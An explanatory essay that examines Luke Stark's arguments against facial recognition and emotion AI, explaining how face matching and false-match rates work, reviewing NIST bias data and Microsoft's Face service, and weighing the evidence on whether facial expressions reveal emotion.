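# Luke Stark's arguments against facial recognition and emotion AI

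## Who is Luke Stark, and what do these technologies do?

Luke Stark is a historian of computing who studies how software measures, models and responds to human emotion. He is an assistant professor at Western University in London, Ontario. Before that he was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in Montreal, where he wrote one critique of technologies Microsoft was selling and began another. In the first, a 2019 essay, he compares facial recognition to plutonium and argues for banning it for almost all practical purposes. The second is a paper with the computer scientist Jesse Hoey on the ethics of emotion AI, which infers, models or responds to emotion from faces, voices, text, bodily signals or behaviour. In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from Azure Face, its cloud service for analysing faces, though no known source credits Stark's work with that decision.

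### Stark's career and the two works

Stark studied history at the University of Toronto and earned a doctorate in media, culture and communication at New York University in 2016. His staff profile, Western University's *Charles Luke Stark*, also lists fellowships in sociology at Dartmouth College and at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. During the Dartmouth fellowship he described himself in The Conversation as "a historian of digital technologies". He has a contract with the MIT Press for a book called *Reordering Emotion*. In his CV, *Luke Stark*, he describes it as a history of affective computing (the branch of computer science concerned with emotion) that starts in the 1940s with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control.

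At Microsoft, Stark belonged to FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI), a research group that studies the social effects of AI. Its members draw on sociology, anthropology, law and media studies as well as computer science, according to Microsoft Research's *FATE*. The Montreal branch, which Microsoft Research introduced as "a new team", set out to understand the limits of computational systems and their impacts on people and societies. A historian critical of facial recognition therefore fit in there. FATE researchers publish in academic venues, as other researchers do.

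People easily confuse the two works or treat both as Microsoft documents, so the dates and affiliations matter. Stark published *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019) in the spring issue of *XRDS*, a student magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, with a biography that places him in the FATE group in Montreal. He discloses in the text that he works for Microsoft Research and adds that the views are his own and "do not represent those of Microsoft Research or Microsoft more broadly". He made the same comparison in public that month, in an interview about emojis, the Pixar film *Inside Out* and "the plutonium of AI" that the Good Code Podcast (2019) released on 26 March.

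Stark and Hoey, who is at the University of Waterloo, first gave a short abstract, *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* (2019), to the Association of Internet Researchers conference, held in Brisbane from 2 to 5 October. It again lists Stark's affiliation as Microsoft Research Montreal. The full paper, *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, came out in March 2021 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and lists his affiliation as Western. His CV lists courses there from the autumn of 2020. Stark therefore began the project while at Microsoft and had left by the time the full paper appeared.

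Stark has continued to work on the subject since. In 2021 he declined a Google Research Scholar Award to protest what Western University calls Google's unfair treatment of its AI ethics team. That December, Yin (2021) reported in *Can machines really read our emotions?* that Stark had a Canadian government research grant for his project on the political economy of emotion AI. He now co-directs Western's Starling Centre for Just Technologies and Just Societies.

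### Four operations on a face

People use "facial recognition" for almost anything a computer does with a face. In the same month as Stark's essay, Microsoft's *Transparency Note* (2019), a guide for customers of its Face service, clearly described four operations that should be distinguished.

The software first checks whether an image contains any human faces and returns a box around each one. This step, called detection, does not identify whose face it is, but every other operation depends on it.

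Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. For example, when a customer opens a banking app and gives an account number, the software compares the face at the camera with the single face on file for that account. Engineers call this one-to-one matching.

Identification is used to name an unknown person in a picture when there is no claimed identity to check. The software compares the picture with every face in a database and returns the closest candidates, which is called one-to-many matching. Verification and identification together make up facial recognition in the strict sense.

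The last operation is inferring attributes, usually called facial analysis. The software estimates a person's age, gender or emotion from the image, and can do so without identifying the person. Microsoft described its attribute functions as "completely separate" from verification and identification, and stressed that the service did not estimate age or gender as a step in recognising someone. A company or a legislature can therefore restrict facial analysis without restricting recognition, or the reverse. Stark's 2019 essay is mainly about recognition and his paper with Hoey is about emotion, but his basic objection in the essay, to attaching numbers to faces at all, seems to apply to both.

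### How a face becomes numbers

To compare two faces, the software extracts features from each image into a machine-readable form called a template. It then compares the templates instead of the images. Microsoft told customers that its service did not keep the images and that nobody could reconstruct an image from a template.

In modern systems, a neural network produces the template, which is typically a list of a hundred or more numbers. The individual numbers don't usually measure anything a person would name, such as the width of a nose. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

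A toy case with three numbers shows the comparison. Suppose the stored template for an account holder is (0.6, 0.8, 0.0) and a new photograph gives (0.64, 0.76, 0.11). One common measure of similarity, for lists scaled to a length of about 1 as these are, is to multiply the entries in pairs and add up the results:

0.6 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.0 × 0.11 = 0.99

A stranger whose photograph gives (0.8, 0.0, 0.6) scores only 0.48 against the same stored template. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.9, the software accepts the first photograph and rejects the second. (The numbers are invented, and products differ in how they calculate the score.)

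Microsoft's service likewise returned a match score between 0 and 1 and let customers set the threshold for a match. At a threshold of 0, every face matches every other, and at 1 almost nothing matches, because two photographs of the same person are never quite alike. Between those extremes, a lower threshold produces more false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, and a higher threshold produces more misses, in which it fails to recognise the right person.

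The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Microsoft contrasted a banking app, where a false match lets a stranger into an account, with a program that sorts family photographs, where a false match means a moment's scrolling for the user. The bank should choose a strict threshold and give customers another way to log in, such as a code sent to their phone.

### Why a search makes more mistakes than a check

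The size of the database also affects the risk. A hypothetical system with a false-match rate of one in a million would wrongly match two different people once in every million comparisons. A one-to-one check involves only one comparison, so an impostor would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting through.

If the same system searches a database of one million people, none of whom is the person in the picture, it makes a million comparisons. Each still has a one-in-a-million chance of error, so the search returns one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

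The table applies that rate to the largest groups of people that Microsoft's Face service supported at different dates, according to its release notes. The rate is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not a measurement of any product.

| People in the database | When Microsoft supported it | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a one-to-one check) | throughout | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
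| 10,000 | from May 2017 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 million | from March 2018 | 1 | about 63% |
| 75 million | preview, April 2021 | 75 | practically certain |

An operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold. But to make a search of a million people as safe as the single check, the false-match rate would have to fall to about one in a trillion, and a threshold that strict would miss many more true matches. Searching fewer people also helps. Microsoft suggested that an airline compare a passenger only with the ticket-holders for that flight. With 200 ticket-holders, the illustrative system would produce a false match in about one search in 5,000.

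If anything, real searches are more prone to error than the example, which assumes unrelated faces. Real databases contain twins, siblings and lookalikes, and error rates may differ between groups of people. In its guide, Microsoft recommended verification over identification for secure access to buildings and other key security functions, and said that in most cases a person should review the results. In a police search, each false match points to someone who has nothing to do with the case.

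### What Microsoft's Face service offered in 2019

By 2019 any developer with an Azure account could add all four operations to a program without training a model. Microsoft's *Face Client*, a technical specification from about mid-2019, covers detection of up to 100 faces in one image, verification, and identification against large groups. It also covers finding similar-looking faces and sorting unknown faces into groups.

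The same specification lists fourteen attributes that the service could return with a detected face. Some, such as blur, exposure and noise, describe the picture. Others describe the person's age, gender, smile, facial hair, hair, makeup and emotion.

Microsoft first offered emotion recognition as a separate product, then added it to the Face service in March 2017, which let developers get emotions in the same call as age and gender. The service returned a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each of anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. In a 2017 demonstration of the separate product, on Microsoft's *Cognitive Services*, the sample face scored 1.00000 for happiness and 0.00000 for anger.

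The five decimal places make the scores look precise, and Microsoft's *Emotion Recognition for MS Cognitive Services* outlines how the software was trained to produce them, at least in the original 2015 project. The researchers had more than ten crowd workers label each training image and trained the network on the spread of their answers. If seven of ten workers chose happiness and three chose neutral, say, the network would learn to give that picture roughly 0.7 and 0.3. On this account, the score predicts what onlookers would call the expression. Microsoft does not mention asking the people in the photographs what they felt. In the 2021 paper, Stark and Hoey take up the psychological question of whether onlookers' labels are a good guide to feeling.

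Microsoft gave customers little help in judging the accuracy of its attribute predictions. Its ten-page accuracy guide covered verification and identification, and a footnote excluded attribute predictions and their limitations. In the specification, Microsoft warned that results for some attributes "may not be highly accurate", but it didn't name those attributes.

### Brad Smith's call for regulation

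Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly raised concerns about facial recognition before Stark, who also worked at the company. On 13 July 2018, Smith called for government regulation of the technology in a post, Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018). In June, during the controversy over the separation of immigrant families at the southern US border, people had publicly criticised Microsoft over a marketing post about its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which mentioned a possible use of facial recognition. Smith replied that the agency was using the contract for email, calendars and document management, not facial recognition.

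Smith then argued more generally that facial recognition could help find a missing child or tell a blind person who has just entered the room, but that a government could also use it to follow someone's movements for a month or record everyone at a political rally. He accepted that the systems of the day were less accurate for women and people of color, but he did not think better accuracy would be enough, since an unbiased system would still make some errors and raise questions about basic freedoms.

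Smith wanted Congress to set up a bipartisan expert commission and then legislate. His questions for lawmakers included whether police use should require human oversight, whether the law should set minimum levels of accuracy, whether shops should have to post notices or obtain consent, and what rights a misidentified person should have. He wanted government to make these decisions because elected representatives have a legitimacy that companies lack, and because if one company holds back, its competitors can supply the same customers.

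Smith promised that Microsoft would work on bias, publish a set of principles, and move more slowly in consulting and contract work on facial recognition, where it had already turned down some requests. The promised slowdown did not cover off-the-shelf tools, which Smith conceded are harder for a company to control than its own consultants' projects. Four months earlier, Microsoft had announced that customers of its off-the-shelf Face service could search up to a million people. Smith did not mention emotion inference, which the same service offered.

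Smith opened his post by saying that all tools, even a broom, can serve good or ill. In the essay, Stark rejects that premise and holds that facial recognition is harmful whatever its makers intend. He nonetheless cites the post as evidence that even a company invested in the technology recognises some of its dangers. Smith pointed to cars, air safety, food and pharmaceuticals as fields where regulation had served the public well, and Stark remarks that "one could easily have added hazardous waste to the list".

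## Why did Stark compare facial recognition to plutonium?

Stark compares facial recognition to plutonium because he thinks both do harm by their nature. Plutonium has a few specialised uses, such as powering instruments on space probes, and governments control it tightly because it is so dangerous if it spreads. Stark wants them to treat facial recognition the same way. His argument has six steps:

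1. Facial recognition software gives human faces numerical values.
2. Nobody can separate that from comparing, ordering and ranking the people the faces belong to.
3. Sorting people by their bodies in this way is how societies construct race and make it visible.
4. The software therefore does racial harm even if it never makes a mistake.
5. Its benefits are small, because other tools do the same jobs.
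6. Governments should therefore ban it for almost all practical purposes and closely regulate the few exceptions.

Stark's argument depends mainly on the link between numbers and race. He takes it from the scholar Simone Browne, who uses the term "digital epidermalization" for the imposition of race on the body through digital classification. On this view, people make racial categories and attach them to bodies, a process called racialization, so race is not a biological fact that a camera could detect. For several centuries, scientists and officials have racialized people partly by reducing bodies to signs that they can file and compare. Stark adds the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of racism as a way of dividing a population into groups so that authorities can treat some lives as worth less than others, a ranking that numbers help to make look natural.

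Stark says that facial recognition would push even a society without racism towards racism. He has no example, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim.

Stark also writes that all racism involves essentializing, by which he means stripping away context to focus on particular features, but he concedes that not all essentializing is racist. A shoe shop essentializes in this sense when it measures feet, for example. This concession weakens the step from numbers to race, so Stark needs a further reason to class measuring faces as racist. He relies mostly on history, since people have long measured faces to rank races.

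### Policing, identity checks and face filters

Stark finds no benefits large enough to justify the harm. He likens police use of facial recognition to demolishing an ordinary office building with a tactical nuclear weapon. He points to reports on racial discrimination and threats to civil liberties in the United States, and to China's detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In his view, police use would oppress Black Americans even if everyone who built and ran the system meant well.

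Stark applies a test to online identity checks that he borrows from Sebastian Benthall, who had answered a question Stark asked on Twitter. Benthall advised against building a machine-learning system for a class of decisions if a better system without machine learning already exists. Stark loosens the test by requiring only that the alternative do the job "as well". He compares checking identity by face to heating homes with plutonium.

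Passwords may not do the job as well, because people forget them, reuse them and type them into fraudulent websites. But a face is hard to keep secret. In *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother (2026), a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, notes that an impostor can easily take someone's photograph from social media, whereas fingerprints and irises are harder to steal.

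Race is most explicit in Stark's examples from entertainment. In 2016 Snapchat offered a Bob Marley filter that many commentators called digital blackface. In 2017 FaceApp released a "Hot" filter that lightened people's skin, and later released filters labelled "Asian", "Black", "Caucasian" and "Indian". Stark also objects to animated emoji that copy the user's expression, because they get people used to having their faces scanned.

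But these filters are poor evidence about facial recognition. They find a face and alter it without identifying whose it is, and FaceApp's staff chose the racial labels. The emoji example is better because it concerns how a harmless product can prepare people for a harmful one.

### The argument from surveillance

The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger had already called for a total ban on facial recognition in August 2018, for different reasons from Stark's. They argued that people cannot easily hide or change their faces, that governments hold databases linking faces to names, such as driving licence records, and that cameras are cheap and widespread. Faces are also central to people's identities and social lives. Together these facts make it possible to identify and follow anyone in public.

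Stark agrees with Hartzog and Selinger but thinks the problem is more fundamental. They object to what people can do with facial recognition, so preventing tracking would address much of their concern. Stark would still object, because the software would still turn faces into numbers.

Better accuracy strengthens Hartzog and Selinger's surveillance argument, because a more accurate system is better at following people, but it does not affect Stark's central claim. Hartzog and Selinger's case for a ban is also easier to defend, because they do not need to show that a face template has anything to do with race.

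The Ploughshares Monitor's *The "plutonium of AI"* (2019), an early response to Stark's essay, repeated his comparison and his point about racial classification, then focused mostly on surveillance in China and Britain. It warned that more accurate tools could bring even closer scrutiny of minorities whom police already watch heavily, and ended by suggesting that only a ban might protect civilians.

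### What the error rates show

Stark cites the bias measured in *Gender Shades* (2018) as supporting evidence. In that study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, classified people as men or women. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by skin type and gender. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

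Those results are for 2018 products. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that they also concern facial analysis rather than recognition.

The best evidence on recognition itself comes from NIST. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) used 18.27 million images from NIST's collection and reported more false matches for women, for Africans and East Asians, and for old and very young people. The think tank ITIF objected in *The Critics Were Wrong* that some of the most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences in false matches between groups when searching a database.

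Many products still produce far more false matches for some groups than for others. In NIST's results from March 2025, the ten best one-to-one algorithms produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The rate was 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. Grother's slides from June 2026 include a 2023 algorithm that wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The rate at which algorithms fail to match two photos of the same person varies much less between groups.

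According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the tests compare people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are more likely to look alike than two people picked at random. This makes the tests harder for the software. Estimates for the smallest groups are also noisy, and wrongly labelled visa photographs can be counted as false matches. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap his firm sees in practice is about 1.5-fold. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but NIST's passport-style photographs do differ from what most customers use.

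How much a gap matters depends on who is in the database and whom the operator searches for. Grother gives an example with two groups whose members never match each other. Group A has 20,000 people in the database and a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000. Group B has 80,000 people and a rate of 1 in 10 million. The operator runs 1,000 searches on people from each group, none of whom is in the database:

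- Group A: 1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200 false matches
- Group B: 1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8 false matches

Group A gets 25 times as many, despite being a fifth of the database. If the operator also searches for people from group A more often, the difference grows in proportion. Something like this happened at Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters. It installed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, and staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

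This is strong evidence that facial recognition can discriminate, but not that it must. Some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that much depends on the training data. Some developers have narrowed the gaps between groups from one version to the next, while others have let them widen. Error rates cannot settle Stark's main claim, because that claim is about a system that makes no errors.

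### Does a similarity score rank people or assign race?

A one-to-one check compares only two pictures, so it doesn't rank anyone, and its score doesn't label anyone's race. A search does rank the people in a database, but only by how closely they resemble the person in the picture. Stark's argument depends on a ranking in which some people count for more than others, and the mathematics does not produce one.

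NIST's data do support a weaker version of his claim. In Grother's chart for that same 2023 algorithm, two different Ghanaian men aged 20 to 35 match about once in 1,550 comparisons. A Ghanaian and a Pole of that age match about once in a million, or less. The software tends to score people from the same region as more alike, even though sorting by ancestry isn't its task. An operator could probably use the templates to sort faces by apparent race. That is a good reason to worry about who holds the templates, but it falls well short of showing that every comparison imposes a race on someone.

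Unlocking a phone and searching a police database also seem too different to carry the same harm. The phone's owner has chosen to use the feature, and the phone compares a face only with the owner's. When NIST released the 2019 study, Grother said that if the phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner can usually try again, whereas a false match in a database search puts someone on a list for further scrutiny.

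Police often run facial recognition searches without a minimum similarity score. The software returns a fixed number of candidates however poor the resemblance, so when the culprit is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search based on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

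Stark could reply that unlocking a phone with facial recognition relies on the same technique as police systems and makes the public comfortable with them. That may be true, but it is a claim about habits and politics. It would justify banning facial recognition on phones only if banning police use directly were not enough.

### How far the comparison with plutonium holds

The comparison best fits the way the harm spreads. People who never chose facial recognition still walk past the cameras, and someone whose face is in a database cannot get a new face. A system is also easier to keep out than to remove once police forces and shops depend on it.

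Stark gets some details about plutonium wrong. He calls it element 93, but it is element 94, and he calls it the chief component of nuclear waste, though it makes up only about 1% of spent reactor fuel. More seriously, he omits its sizeable civilian use. France recycles plutonium from spent fuel into new fuel for its power stations, under licences, guards and inspections. Someone who took the comparison literally could therefore favour a licensed industry rather than a near-total ban.

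Facial recognition is also harder to contain than plutonium. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which inspectors can find. Anyone can copy software, and developers can train it on pictures from the web. One academic dataset has ten million images of about 100,000 people. Governments would have to control the technology's use more than its possession, as San Francisco did in May 2019 when it barred its own agencies from using facial recognition.

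Finally, physicists can measure the radiation plutonium gives off and estimate what a given dose does to the body. Stark offers no comparable way to measure the social toxicity of unlocking a phone with facial recognition, so a reader who doubts that it is toxic has no measurement to check.

### The case for regulated use

The best case for regulation begins with benefits that Stark does not weigh. Police in New Delhi used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and New York's police used it to help make 2,878 arrests in five years. Stark cites Brad Smith's 2018 post for the idea that the technology could help visually impaired people, but does not mention the post's example of a missing child.

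Benthall's test favours the software here. A person can remember perhaps 5,000 faces, by Grother's estimate, while algorithms search databases of 12 million. No older method does that job as well. Stark would have to rely on his view that the harm outweighs the benefit, but his essay estimates neither. He could fairly add that arrest counts do not show how many of the people were guilty, or how many the police would have caught anyway.

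Supporters of regulation can also argue that rules would prevent the worst mistakes. In Gatlin's case, the picture was too poor to search with, and police made the arrest without corroborating evidence. A law could forbid both practices. Having a person check the result is not enough, though, because the software is often better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. Stark answers that all such proposals fix errors, which are not his main objection.

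His 2019 position leaves some room for regulation. He suggests that the US Food and Drug Administration might regulate recognition devices for visually impaired people, as it does some health apps, and he mentions the tightly monitored medical and security uses of plutonium as a model. This is hard to reconcile with his premises. If attaching numbers to faces is always racializing, a blind person's device does it too, so he must think that a large enough benefit can sometimes outweigh the harm. Once he accepts that, he has to argue against other uses case by case.

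### From faces to any bodily signal

Three years later, Stark widened the argument and dropped that exception. He wrote *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with Jevan Hutson, a technology policy advocate with a law degree. They compare much of today's AI to physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from appearance, and to phrenology, which judged it from the shape of the skull. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank people's body composition, protected status (such as race or gender), character, capabilities or future prospects from their physical or behavioural characteristics. Those characteristics can include voice, gait and heart rate as well as the face.

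They had practical reasons for such a wide definition. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, announced in January 2021 that it would stop analysing faces but continue analysing intonation and behaviour. In Washington State, technology companies backed a bill that defined facial recognition to exclude facial analysis and emotion inference. A law that covered only faces, or only identification, would miss these products.

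Stark and Hutson count even face detection as crudely physiognomic, because the software has to infer a face from a pattern of pixels. They add that it is degrading when software fails to detect that someone has a face. They expect to be criticized for lumping benign technologies together with harmful ones, and they accept the criticism, replying that many common technologies rest on physiognomic assumptions. At one point they write that their definition covers any computer system using AI, which cannot be what they mean, since that would include a spam filter.

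The argument is much stronger against predicting character than against recognising people. Better engineering will not let software find criminality in a face if it is not there. But two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and software often judges this correctly. The objection that physiognomy claims knowledge nobody can have therefore does not apply to a correct match.

Stark and Hutson make four proposals to US lawmakers:

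- **Abolition.** Lawmakers should reject physiognomic AI outright. Notice, consent and human review would only legitimise it, much as giving a phrenologist a supervisor would not make it right to measure skulls.
- **Consumer protection.** Lawmakers should declare it unfair and deceptive in itself. Otherwise the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would have to disprove each company's claims one at a time.
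- **Biometric privacy.** States should add it to the practices that their biometric laws prohibit. Illinois, for instance, already bars companies from selling or profiting from people's biometric data.
- **Civil rights.** Lawmakers should ban it in places of public accommodation, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres.

The consumer-protection proposal seems the most useful, because regulators wouldn't have to argue over the accuracy of every new product. But it would need a narrower definition to avoid outlawing the face detection in an ordinary camera.

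Stark and Hutson also respond to the objection that more data would improve the systems. They argue that data cannot correct a false premise, and that collecting more of it would mean more surveillance. They answer concerns about innovation by arguing that some innovation is worth stifling and that phrenology was also profitable.

Stark and Hutson's answer on accessibility is their weakest. They reject all assistive uses, including, it seems, the kind of device Stark was willing to allow in 2019, because automated exam monitoring already threatens the dignity and rights of disabled students, and because phrenologists also believed they were making society fairer. But phrenology was false, whereas a device that correctly tells a blind person who has come into the room works, and Stark and Hutson do not weigh what its user would lose without it.

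## What did Stark and Hoey find wrong with emotion AI?

Stark and Hoey's main objection is that emotion AI tries to measure something psychologists and philosophers don't agree how to define. Anyone who builds a system therefore has to choose a definition of emotion and then choose measurable signals to stand in for it. Both choices affect the results a teacher or an employer gets about someone. For this reason, in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Stark and Hoey refuse to take computer scientists "at their word" that their models can produce ground truth about emotion, meaning correct answers for training and testing software. They also raise ethical objections, some of which would apply even if the software were accurate.

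### Three theories and one scowl

Stark and Hoey sort theories of emotion into three camps, as Royer (2021) explains in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)*. Experiential theorists think an emotion is a conscious feeling, including its bodily sensations. Evaluative theorists, whose approach grew out of the cognitive psychology of the 1960s, think it is closer to a judgement about something, since people are angry at a person or afraid of an exam. Motivational theorists, including the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who argued that humans have nine innate affects, treat it as an inner state that drives behaviour towards a goal. Many theorists combine these ideas in what Stark and Hoey call hybrid theories.

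Suppose a student in an online lesson scowls at a maths exercise, and the school's software has to interpret the scowl. Each theory supports a different inference:

| Theory | What the scowl might indicate | What else the software would need |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | The student feels angry or tense | The student's own account, or bodily signs such as heart rate |
| Evaluative | The student thinks the exercise is unfair | What the student is looking at and expected to see |
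| Motivational | The student is about to give up, or to try harder | What the student does next |

A teacher would respond differently in each case, by asking how the student feels, checking the exercise or offering help. The teacher can't tell which of these to do from a score of 0.9 for anger.

Some psychologists would start from a person's judgements about a situation rather than from a label like anger. According to the appraisal theories that Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) tested in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, separate judgements produce separate parts of an expression. A lowered brow might reflect the student's judgement that something is in the way. Observers infer these judgements before naming an emotion.

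Stark and Hoey describe the underlying difficulty in terms taken from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. An episode of anger can include a feeling, a judgement, a racing heart, a facial movement and an urge to act. Prinz's "problem of parts" is to decide which of these are essential to the emotion, and his "problem of plenty" is to explain how they work together. A developer who trains software on photographs in effect answers the problem of parts by treating the face as essential, perhaps only because a camera can record it.

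### Signals that stand in for feelings

Stark and Hoey also classify systems by the data they use as a proxy for emotion. Cameras record faces, gait and body heat, and microphones record tone of voice and cadence. Sensors measure touch, movement, blood flow and how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. Phones and websites log behaviour over time, such as how someone types, and software analyses the words and emoji people use. Companies and researchers can combine these signals into a profile of someone's habits and inner life, a practice called digital phenotyping.

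A developer's theory of emotion affects how they interpret the data. A developer with an experiential theory might read a fast heartbeat as a sign that someone feels afraid, while one with a motivational theory might read it as a sign that the person is about to run. A developer with an evaluative theory couldn't draw either conclusion without knowing what the person is reacting to. According to Royer, computer scientists often skip this step by treating affect, an immediate bodily response, as the same thing as emotion.

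Some systems avoid the problem because they don't need a theory of inner feeling. Facebook's reaction icons, for example, only record the expression a user chose to display. But a company faces the same problem if it treats a click on the laughing face as proof of amusement, since people also click it to be polite.

### Why Basic Emotion Theory suits engineers

Most commercial emotion AI relies on Basic Emotion Theory, which Paul Ekman developed from Tomkins's work in the 1970s. Ekman proposed that each of a few basic emotions has a bodily signal, such as a facial expression, that people everywhere can recognise. Royer calls the theory scientifically shaky but thinks it is easier to build into AI than rival theories.

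The theory appeals to engineers because it gives them a short list of labels and a visible sign for each. If it is true, they can train one classifier on photographs and sell it in every country, without asking anyone how they feel or what has just happened to them. Rosalind Picard's book *Affective Computing* had already encouraged computer scientists to treat emotional expression as information that a computer could process.

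Ekman also published a notation for facial expressions, the Facial Action Coding System, with Wallace Friesen in 1978. It gives each visible facial movement a number. For example, 4 is a lowered brow, and 6 and 12 together are the raised cheeks and lifted lip corners of a smile. The system only describes movements, so anyone who says that 4, 5, 7 and 23 together express anger is adding a claim of their own.

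Software that reads faces can misread a facial movement, or it can read the movement correctly and infer the wrong emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, report that automated coding agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest with less controlled pictures, accuracy fell below 83%. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, but that only helps software read the movements.

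Microsoft made the second step explicitly on its website, where it described the emotions its software recognised as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions" (quoted by Barrett and colleagues).

### BayesACT, an alternative that starts from the situation

Hoey helped develop a different approach, Bayesian Affect Control Theory (BayesACT). It combines probability with the sociological theory that people try to keep events in line with their culture's expectations. Researchers ask people to rate identities and actions on three scales: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (quiet to lively). The average ratings for each identity form its expected profile.

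Suppose people rate a nurse at 2.5 for evaluation, 1.5 for potency and 0.5 for activity. A nurse then shouts at a patient and leaves an impression of −0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The model measures the gap, called deflection, by squaring the three differences and adding them up:

(2.5 − (−0.5))² + (1.5 − 1.0)² + (0.5 − 1.5)² = 9 + 0.25 + 1 = 10.25

A nurse who comforts the patient might leave an impression of 2.3, 1.7 and 0.3, which gives a deflection of only 0.12. (These numbers are invented, and the full model adds similar sums for the action and the patient.) In the theory, events with high deflection feel wrong, and people try to reduce the deflection. After such an event, the nurse might apologise, or onlookers might decide that the nurse is a bully.

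The Bayesian part deals with uncertainty about how people see themselves. For example, a digital assistant might prompt a woman with dementia to wash her hands. It starts with a 50% chance that she sees herself as a patient who wants help and a 50% chance that she sees herself as independent. She snaps at a blunt instruction. If an independent person would do that 60% of the time and a willing patient 20%, the chance that she sees herself as independent rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. The assistant can then switch to a gentle suggestion.

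In BayesACT, the meaning of a scowl depends on who is scowling at whom and what came before, which is an advantage over Basic Emotion Theory. But the ratings are averages for a culture, and Royer notes that systems based on them can steer users towards socially normative behaviour. If a woman's idea of how a daughter should behave differs from the average, the model would tend to treat her behaviour as a deviation. BayesACT could describe social norms more accurately than a face classifier does, but also put more pressure on people to follow them.

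### How often do angry people scowl?

The strongest evidence for Stark and Hoey's doubts about faces comes from Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether people reliably make the expected face when they have one of these emotions, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. They also asked how researchers could know that the people they studied really had the emotion.

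People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they usually don't. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, put the rate at less than 30% in a remark that the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* reprinted, and at about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019).

*What's Not Written on Your Face*, an article about the review and its lessons for AI teams, misstates this figure as the share of scowls that indicate anger. That share also depends on how often people are angry and how often they scowl for other reasons.

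Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 30 of those. They also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, perhaps from concentration or bright sun, which adds 45 scowls. Only 30 of the 75 scowls, or 40%, then go with anger. A scowl is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance of anger from 10% to 40%. But software that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong more often than right, and would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments. If the person scowled in only 1% of the other moments, 77% of scowls would go with anger. (Only the 30% comes from the research.)

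Barrett and colleagues think earlier researchers found so much agreement about what faces express partly because of the method they used. Many researchers asked people to match a face to one of a few emotion words, which ruled out answers like "puzzled" or "in pain". Agreement drops when people can choose their own words. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but often used the same word for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkled faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea thought the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear was a threat to attack.

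Barrett and colleagues list 18 results from small-scale societies, excluding happiness. Eleven don't support the usual view, two support it weakly, two moderately and three strongly. Two of the three strong results seem to come from the same 15 people in Borneo, and the third comes from a 1971 study by Ekman and Friesen. This is little evidence for claiming that a product works everywhere.

Researchers also know more about how people judge facial expressions than about how people produce them. *From seeing to showing* (2026) suggests that the long dominance of Basic Emotion Theory may have contributed to this gap. The gap matters for software such as Microsoft's original emotion project, which was trained on onlookers' labels.

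Other bodily signals are also unreliable signs of emotion. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry, and it also rises in other emotions. Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure, alone or in combination, that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, though they acknowledge that current instruments may be too crude.

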